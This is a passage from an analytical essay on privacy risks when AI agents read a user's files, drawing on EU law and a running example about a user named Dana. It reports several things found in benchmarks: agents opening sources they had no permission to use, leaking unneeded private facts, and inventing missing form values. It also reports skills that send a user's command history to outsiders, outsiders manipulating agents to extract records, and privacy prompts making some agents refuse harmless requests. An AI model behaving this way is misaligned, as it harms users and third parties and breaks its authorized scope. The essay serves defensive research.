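In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal for one organization just because another could identify the people in it. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept" of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Member states rejected the amendment in the position they announced on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

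They did support an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Because the exception covers operation, it could apply to agents. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. A November 17 entry on the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

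### When every file passes the test

Even if someone clearly has to obey the rule, minimization may not prevent mosaic inference. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent should read only what its task needs.
2. People judge need one item at a time.
3. A set of items can support a sensitive conclusion that no single item supports.
4. Therefore, people can correctly approve every item and still let the agent reach the conclusion.

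The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a task sometimes needs every item in a mosaic. Qiao and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from such tasks, so it does not show how common they are. Dana's laptop is a counterexample because planning her week requires only one of the three traces. Judging the files one by one would have prevented the agent from combining them.

Data minimization could protect people better against mosaics, which are inferences that depend on several files, than against single revealing files. It limits the files an agent can open (its reachable scope) to those the user's task permits it to use (its authorized scope). Suppose the authorized scope is a random tenth of the files on a disk. A letter that reveals Dana's illness has a 1 in 10 chance of being included, but three files that reveal it only in combination have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of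 all being included.

However, the files a task requires aren't a random sample. If Dana asks an agent to sort out her Tuesdays, it needs the files that could show why she is away on Tuesdays. So the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is far too optimistic for tasks that concern the same part of a person's life as the secret.

The second premise fits permission prompts and folder settings better than it fits European law. The European Union defines processing to include operations on sets of personal data and lists "alignment or combination" among them. An organization may therefore have to justify combining two files as well as reading each one. In the expense-report example, the agent needs the calendar and the contact card to name the lunch guest, but it doesn't need to connect the guest's employer with a search about non-compete agreements.

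This reading of the law weakens the argument in theory but is hard to apply, because once both files are in a model's context, nobody can easily check whether the model has connected them. Lahjouji and Colaco find that leakage from combining sources is one of the two risks that existing safeguards cover least.

Nobody could review every combination either, because twenty files form more than a million sets of two or more. A reviewer could instead check only what sensitive facts all twenty support together. This might miss what a smaller set suggests on its own, because another file can change its meaning, as the enrolment e-mail for Dana's class does. The reviewer would also have to infer facts about Dana's health to decide whether the agent could. Under the GDPR, such a check, if automated, would probably be profiling, which includes using personal data to analyse someone's health.

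The argument therefore shows that minimization is not enough by itself. Minimization still helps, because an agent can't combine files it never reads, but the argument supports also limiting what an agent may combine and pass on.

### Search, personalization and consent

A practical objection is that an agent can't know which files it needs until it has looked at them. Kochar and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of minimization for agents. A request in ordinary language does not specify the data it requires, and asking the user about each file would burden them.

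People looking for a lost invoice face the same problem, and they don't usually start by reading every letter in the house. An agent can list likely folders, open the most promising files, and ask for wider access if these don't contain the answer. It will still read some irrelevant files, and with a cloud model, the provider will already have received their contents. The objection shows that some tasks require wider access partway through, but gives no reason to start with access to the whole disk.

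People who want an agent that knows them can still have one under minimization, since personalization can itself be the purpose for using data. But remembering that Dana prefers aisle seats does not require reading her medical letters. Kochar and colleagues would let an agent draw inferences for personalized recommendations only if the user explicitly chose this. In one of their prototypes, eight ordinary web searches were enough to build a profile covering health, money, housing and job status. When the user opted out, the system still made the inferences but did not store them.

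Under the GDPR, the duty to minimize data still applies after Dana clicks "allow" to give an agent access, because even valid consent only gives an organization a legal basis for processing. Consent must also be specific and informed, and it covers only data about the person who gives it. Dana can't consent for the friend who wrote to her about a diagnosis.

Such consent may also be poorly informed. Wang and colleagues found that people are poor at predicting what a model can infer from a text. Someone who shares a folder has agreed to let the agent read it, but may not know what the agent could infer by combining the folder with a browser history.

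Maryland avoids this problem by disregarding consent when sensitive data are not strictly necessary for the service a person requests. An adult who wants an agent to search their health records for patterns can still request that as a service, so the rule is less paternalistic than it may seem. But a company can't require access to those records as a condition of something unrelated, such as help with an expense report.

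### Contextual integrity

An agent can satisfy data minimization but violate contextual integrity, or the reverse. Minimization limits data to what a purpose requires. Contextual integrity, the framework that Roh and colleagues used to judge disclosures, requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of its setting.

Suppose Dana's partner asks an agent to find out from their shared laptop whether she is planning to leave. The agent may need every message it opens, so a necessity test would exclude very little. The search still violates contextual integrity, because Dana wrote to her friends expecting that her partner would not read the messages. By contrast, an agent booking a domestic trip for Dana might tell her that her passport is about to expire. Using the passport would fail the necessity test, since the booking didn't require it, but few people would object.

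The framework also helps with mosaics because it can treat the conclusion as a separate piece of information. Dana's agent may properly see each of her three traces, but her manager should not receive the conclusion that she is in hospital treatment. An agent that decided whether to share this conclusion based on who would receive it would not need a rule about which of the three files was dangerous.

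This only works if the relevant norms exist and the agent can recognize them, and norms for agents that read a whole computer are still forming. Kochar and colleagues also question whether software can follow the boundaries that matter to people. A program can easily keep one chat session separate from another, but a single session may cover both Dana's job and her health.

Minimization works best before the agent reads anything, because limiting what it reads means nobody has to predict what it will conclude. Contextual integrity is more useful once the agent has something to pass on, because a disclosure can then be judged by who will receive it.

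### Which inferences people accept

People's reactions give some evidence about these norms. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences about people from their own ChatGPT histories and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users in the United States tried it. Each chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added up to six that it rated most sensitive, for a total of 215 inferences.

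The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. Average comfort was 3.2 for the 12 inferences people found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.7 for the 23 they found both intrusive and surprising. This suggests that people will be especially uncomfortable with intrusive conclusions from mosaic inference, which they are unlikely to expect because no single message or file states them.

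Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. This objection resembles the principle of data minimization, although it concerned a conclusion rather than the collection of data.

Inaccurate inferences also made people uncomfortable. When one person pasted in a job advertisement, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It mistook another person's one-off request for a habit. It also drew inferences from messages that someone else had typed into a shared account. An agent reading a household computer could easily make the same mistakes.

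Comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and on what it was about. The averages below are out of 5.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

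These differences fit contextual integrity, since people judged the same inference differently depending on who would receive it. But the survey paired each recipient with a single use, so it can't show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. About half the participants did not clearly distinguish advertisers from tools that act for the user.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and people who dislike such inferences may be less likely to volunteer their chat histories. The survey also had no questions about managers, relatives or colleagues, who receive the inferences in many of the most harmful cases. High average comfort with an AI platform is therefore weak evidence that people would accept an agent mentioning a job search in a report to their employer.

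Monteiro and colleagues conclude that limiting inputs can't fully control inference, and that people should also be able to correct, restrict or delete what a system has concluded about them. Dana could then delete a false claim that she is in hospital treatment before it reached anyone else. But she could do this only if the agent recorded its conclusions and showed them to her. On a shared computer, that record might reveal more than any other file.

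## Limiting what an agent can reach and combine

A user can limit what an agent reads by telling it which sources it may use (its authorized scope) or by technically restricting which sources it can open (its reachable scope). Instructions alone don't change the reachable scope, so if it is wider than the authorized scope, the user relies on the agent not to open the other sources. An agent is especially likely to open them when the permitted sources lack something the task seems to require.

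### When a form asks for more than the user provided

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a purchase and gives it the item's name, the purchase date and the reason. The shop's form also requires an order number, which appears only in the user's order history. The agent can leave the field blank, ask the user, invent a number or open the order history. If it opens the history, payment details and other people's names may enter the model's context along with the number.

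In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated four tasks of this kind: a product return, a job application, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They gave each agent a summary with every value the form required except one. The missing value was in more sensitive sources, which the agent could open but had no permission to use. The forms also had optional fields, with help text suggesting that extra details could avoid follow-up questions. The forms contained no hidden instructions. The researchers ran three agent programs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for 640 runs in each condition.

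They report an average unauthorized disclosure of about 37%. This figure averages two scores from successful runs, 36.2% for sensitive facts about the user and 38.6% for facts about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. It is not the share of runs in which an agent disclosed something. An agent that submitted every kind of sensitive fact in a scenario would score 100%. The missing field doesn't count, because the form required it.

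Two other figures in the paper, in the first two columns below, make it possible to calculate how many completed runs involved any disclosure.

| Condition | Task completed | Completed with no unauthorized disclosure | Share of completed runs that disclosed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form, all ordinary task materials | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Persuasive form, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
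| Persuasive form, one field missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| The same, with mild privacy guidance | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| The same, with strict access rules | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

The researchers call the missing field the main cause of disclosure, and supplying it reduced the last figure from 75% to 47%. The help text also had a large effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use a customer's whole account to return a product, its score for disclosing facts about the user was 2.6% on the plain form and 91.9% on the persuasive one. With a plain form and a complete summary, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have.

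Agents sometimes made up the missing value instead of searching for it. In the job application, three models invented an e-mail address in every run. This kept the sensitive sources private, but the applications failed. The researchers suggest that agents are more likely to look for values that are hard to guess, such as an order number.

The strict access rules listed the sources agents could open and the fields they could submit, and instructed them to leave the other fields blank. This is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task requires, but here it was only an instruction. Task completion fell to about 30%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives both 41.1% and 52.8% as the rate without the rules. The paper's introduction reports that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but the detailed results imply about 22%.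 The 77% figure covers all runs except those in which the agent completed the task without disclosure, and in most of the runs it covers, the agent failed the task. The rules therefore reduced disclosure considerably, but agents also completed substantially fewer tasks. Agents also continued to open sensitive sources, even when they did not submit what they found.

Checking the form just before submission worked better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content did not come from the summary. In a test with three models, the score for facts about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and for facts about other people from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65%, because the check never changes a required field. For the same reason, it missed private details that GPT-5.4 had written into required fields, such as an employer's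 name in a description of work experience. The check also runs after the agent has read the sensitive sources, so if the agent uses a cloud model, the provider already has their contents.

### How well agents minimize unaided

Agents also pass on unnecessary data when nothing is missing and no form prompts them to. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, the programming site GitLab and an online shop. Each task came with a conversation or note that contained the information the agent needed and irrelevant private facts. In one example, an agent approved a colleague's code as asked, but its public comment also mentioned someone's upcoming absence.

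Agents running three versions of GPT-4 leaked such facts in 25% to 46% of tasks, compared with 10% to 12% for agents running Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A privacy instruction with worked examples lowered the rates to between 6% and 18%. It also lowered task completion by about 2 to 6 percentage points, partly because some agents refused harmless requests.

The researchers also argue that asking a model whether it should share a fact makes it look more careful than it is in practice, but their comparison appears to use task-completion rates where it should use the agents' privacy scores. The privacy scores in their main results support the argument for GPT-4o, which scored 92% when asked but protected the facts in only 64% of tasks. They don't support it for either Llama model, since both did better in practice than when asked.

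*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,150 tasks that require several tools. For each tool, it recorded which private facts the tool needed. At a clinic, for example, the payment tool needs the last digits of a card but not the patient's symptoms. It then compared this record with what each tool received.

On the 1,150 tasks written for the benchmark, the models scored 92% to 98% for task success, but they also sent tools 16.5% to 28.6% of the facts the tools didn't need. The models with the highest task success were not the ones that sent the fewest unneeded facts. Kimi K2.5 scored 97.7% for task success and sent 27.8% of the unneeded facts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.5% and sent 16.5%.

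Agents leaked most when they wrote free text for other people. In support tickets they included 51% of the unneeded facts, and in handoff messages 35%. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a patient's visit correctly, but its handoff note to another team listed the patient's symptom, insurance type and card digits, when the team needed only the status and the next step. A note like this can bring together facts that had gone to separate tools.

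Both benchmarks give the agent its data at the start, so they measure what it passes on but not how much it chooses to read.

### Before the agent reads

Folder allowlists, sandboxes and separate accounts all limit what an agent can reach. An allowlist names the folders the agent's tools may open, while a sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs. A separate account gives little protection if it can read the user's profile, as the accounts Codex uses on Windows can.

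These barriers don't depend on the model's judgment. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a small preregistered test of coding agents in which a written rules file acted as advice, while an enforced gate blocked every forbidden request.

A barrier can also break up a mosaic that nobody has noticed, for example by keeping an agent that reads Dana's calendar out of her browser's files. But folder limits don't stop an agent from combining details within a folder it can read, and they don't cover websites where the user is logged in, such as the shop that holds the order history. An agent that can't reach a value its task requires may also invent one, as three models did in the job application.

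Ideally, an agent's permissions would change with every task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent that comments on one GitLab issue needs to write in a single comment box, while an agent that summarizes the issue needs only to read it.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a particular job, do more than a task needs. They remove an action and run the task again. The action exceeds least privilege if the user's request did not authorize it, or if the task still succeeds without it. One skill for charting hours of focused work also collected the user's command history and sent it to an outside recipient.

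The researchers found unnecessary or unauthorized actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%. They rewrote a sample of skills so that these actions would run only when a task needed them. This cut the number of such actions that ran by 88.6%, and all the test tasks still succeeded.

The same removal test could show which files a task needs, but testing files one at a time can mislead. If the time of an appointment appears in both a calendar and an e-mail, the task will still succeed if only one is removed, so each will seem unnecessary, but it will fail if both are removed.

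A filter can select individual facts instead of folders. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first is the filter, which receives the user's task and all the user's data and selects what the task requires. The second receives only that selection and deals with an outside party, such as a restaurant or a recruiter. The outside party's messages never reach the filter, so they can't manipulate it into releasing more. If the outside party asks for something the filter withheld, the system can refer the request to the user.

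Without the filter, an agent using Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the facts it should have withheld, but only 45% when the other party invented a reason for wanting them. With the filter, the agent withheld about 97% in both cases, but the share of facts it disclosed when the task called for them fell from 99% to 89%.

The filter needs a clear description of the task. When the description gave only the general area, such as health or recommendations, the share of private facts it withheld fell from 90% to 57%. The filter also can't stop the agent from inferring private facts from the facts it lets through. In a test with manipulative questions, the filter withheld the user's gender in 73% of the cases where it should have, but the agent kept it private in only 39%. One reason is that an agent can guess gender from an e-mail address that contains a first name.

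Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent on invented profiles with 26 labelled fields, such as age and medication. Ordinary files have no such labels, so a filter would have to read them all to decide what to pass on. If the filter ran in the cloud, its provider would receive everything. A small model on the user's own computer could avoid this. AirGapAgent decides on each field separately, but a local model could also judge the selected facts together and leave out one that would reveal more in combination with the others.

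### While the agent works

Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels attached throughout a task. If an agent summarizes a confidential file, the summary is labeled confidential too. Before the agent sends data anywhere, a program outside the model checks the data's label against the destination. Confidential material can't go to a less trusted destination unless a separate step approves its release.

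*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system built on this principle. FlowSeal labels sensitive records by their source and owner, so the agent doesn't have to recognize them as sensitive. It intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If release depends on what a text means, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output, without seeing the agent's conversation. When outsiders tried to get private records from the agent, 0% to 3.3% of the items leaked. FlowSeal scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses tested.

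Labels are well suited to limiting what an agent can combine. A text that draws on Dana's calendar, parking map and visit to the leave page would carry the labels of all three. A rule could allow a message with one or two of these labels and block a message with all three, which a rule about single files can't do. But Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to protect records already known to be sensitive, and none of Dana's three traces would obviously count as one. If the agent wrote that Dana was in treatment, the final comparison might also find no match, because that isn't in any record.

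Labels also tend to accumulate, because once a model has read twenty files, any of them may influence its next sentence. A cautious system would give that sentence the labels of all twenty files and might block most of what the agent writes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that could make the tracking more precise. In both, the agent first writes its plan as code, so a checker can trace, before the plan runs, which data each step would use.

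### Before a tool call goes out

A user might ask for the weather forecast near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. An agent may send the hospital's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found unnecessary private details in 81% to 88% of tool calls by three older models. With explicit privacy instructions, the range was still 36% to 76%.

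Their program intercepts each call and looks for private items. It deletes, generalizes, replaces or shortens those that the tool does not need. It also gives each call a privacy cost:

Privacy cost = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

For each item, *S* is its sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name adds 4 and the street address and postcode add 3 each, for a total of 10. After the program replaces them with "New York, NY", the total is zero.

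On 307 calls by three models, the program reduced the average cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. It typically took less than 2 milliseconds per call. An optional version that queries another model about each item reduced the average cost by 85% to 96%, but took about 0.8 seconds.

All the rewritten calls had a valid format and kept the fields marked as necessary, but when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to completion, four no longer gave an equivalent result. In all four, the program had removed addresses from requests to a map service. The reductions also include only the private items that the program detects. The program's basic version missed more than half of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and a version with name recognition missed about a quarter.

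The privacy cost is a sum, so it doesn't capture what items reveal in combination. Three calls with a privacy cost of 2 each total 6, whether or not they point to an illness when combined. The program still makes separate calls somewhat harder to connect. Across 13 tasks with several calls, it reduced the number of private items that calls had in common from 17 to 5. The penalty that Gurung and colleagues used to train search agents comes closer to addressing mosaics, because it scores new queries together with earlier ones.

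### After the task

Deleting an agent's transcripts and memory files prevents later sessions from using them and leaves less for a thief to copy. This helps limit mosaics, because an agent that keeps notes can combine pieces it collected on different days. It could read Dana's calendar on Monday, her parking map on Tuesday and the record of her visit to the leave page on Wednesday, each for a legitimate task.

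Christodorescu and colleagues consider the related measure of clearing an agent's context whenever the user gives it a new task. They describe this as secure, but say the agent loses information that might have helped with the next task. Clearing the context also can't undo a disclosure or remove copies that a provider holds.

Users can also delete the original traces. Dana's cached parking map has little use once she has parked. If she deletes it, an agent that later reads the rest of her laptop can infer only a 19.5% probability that she is in treatment, instead of 54.8%. The map will open a little more slowly the next time she uses it.

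### When earlier reading decides what may come next

Designers of multilevel databases faced a similar problem decades ago. These databases hold entries at several levels of secrecy and show users only what their clearance allows. The inference problem arises when users can work out a secret from entries they are allowed to see. For example, a database might hide a military flight's cargo but show that the plane is going to an ammunition depot under armed guard.

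A database designer has two main ways to guard against users combining entries to infer a secret. The designer can raise the secrecy level of one of the revealing entries, which protects the secret from everyone without the higher clearance but also prevents them from using that entry for harmless purposes. Alternatively, the system can record what each user has seen and refuse a query if its answer would complete the inference. Both methods require someone to identify the revealing combination first, and neither accounts for what users learned outside the database.

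The Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash formalized in 1989, also makes access depend on what a person has already read. They had in mind consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any company's files. After opening one oil company's files, the consultant may not open a rival oil company's, but may still open a bank's.

A similar rule for an agent would start with a list of sets of files that are revealing when read together. The system would refuse to open a file if the agent would then have read every file in one of those sets. A program can check this quickly without a language model, but someone has to write the list, and it will be incomplete.

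The list also depends on how much suspicion Dana will tolerate. If she sets the limit at 50%, only all three traces together exceed it, so an agent may read any two. At 20%, the agent may not combine the map and the leave page, which together give 23.3%, but it may combine either with the calendar. At 15%, every pair exceeds the limit, so an agent that has read one trace may not read either of the others, much like the consultant who has chosen an oil company.

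Under such a rule, reading unnecessary files can prevent an agent from reading ones it needs later. Suppose the limit is 50% and the agent reads the calendar and the parking map while tidying files. If Dana later asks for help with leave, the system will stop the agent from opening the leave page, which it would have allowed if the agent had never opened the map. An agent in a new session could read the page if it had no access to the earlier session's notes.

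The sessions must therefore stay separate. The Chinese Wall rule restricts writing as well as reading. Otherwise, a consultant could copy an oil company's figures into a file that a colleague advising a rival company can open. Agents can pass information in the same way through memory files and messages to one another. The system also needs its own record of what each agent has read. That record should identify files by neutral codes, because a list of Dana's three file names would itself be revealing.

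### Dana's three files

The table shows what an agent could infer about Dana if it read only what each task required. The estimates are based on the earlier likelihood ratios and the assumption that the traces are independent.

| Task | What the agent needs | Probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a software build | None of the three | 1% |
| Find a free morning | Calendar | 3.9% |
| Plan leave | Calendar and leave policy | 19.5% |
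| Arrange leave and parking for Tuesdays | All three | 54.8% |

An agent that read the whole laptop would reach 54.8% on every task. Limiting what it reads therefore helps most with the build repair, where the agent learns nothing about Dana's health. A folder allowlist is enough for that task, since the project's files are normally in one place.

To find a free morning, the agent needs the calendar but not the titles of appointments, so a filter could pass on only the times when Dana is busy. This wouldn't lower the 3.9%, because the suspicious entry has no title and its weekly pattern is what matters. If the agent needs only one free morning next week, the filter could hide the pattern by showing it only that week.

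To plan Dana's leave, the agent can read the employer's policy without opening her browsing history. But her request shows an interest in leave, just as her visit to the page did. If the request is as informative as the visit, the likelihood ratio is still 6 and the probability is 19.5%. The parking map would raise the probability to 54.8% without improving the plan, so the agent has no reason to open it.

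Limits on reading can't help with the last task, because the agent needs all three pieces to do what Dana asked. A rule based on what the agent has already read would have to block the task or let Dana approve an exception. The remaining controls limit who else can put the pieces together.

The parking company needs a place and times. From a weekly reservation near the hospital, it may be able to infer about as much as it could from the calendar block and the map (16.8%). Rewriting the request can't hide the location, because Dana is reserving a space there. The employer needs the dates of her leave. Regular Tuesday absences and a leave request may together suggest treatment with a probability of 19.5%. Flow labels can keep the parking details out of the leave request, and a check before submission can clear an optional field for the reason. All three pieces remain together in the agent's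 transcript until Dana deletes it. With a cloud model, the provider also receives them.

These estimates assume the recipient knows nothing else about Dana. A manager who starts with the same 20% suspicion as the colleague in the earlier example would reach about 86% from the same leave request, even if the agent disclosed only the dates.
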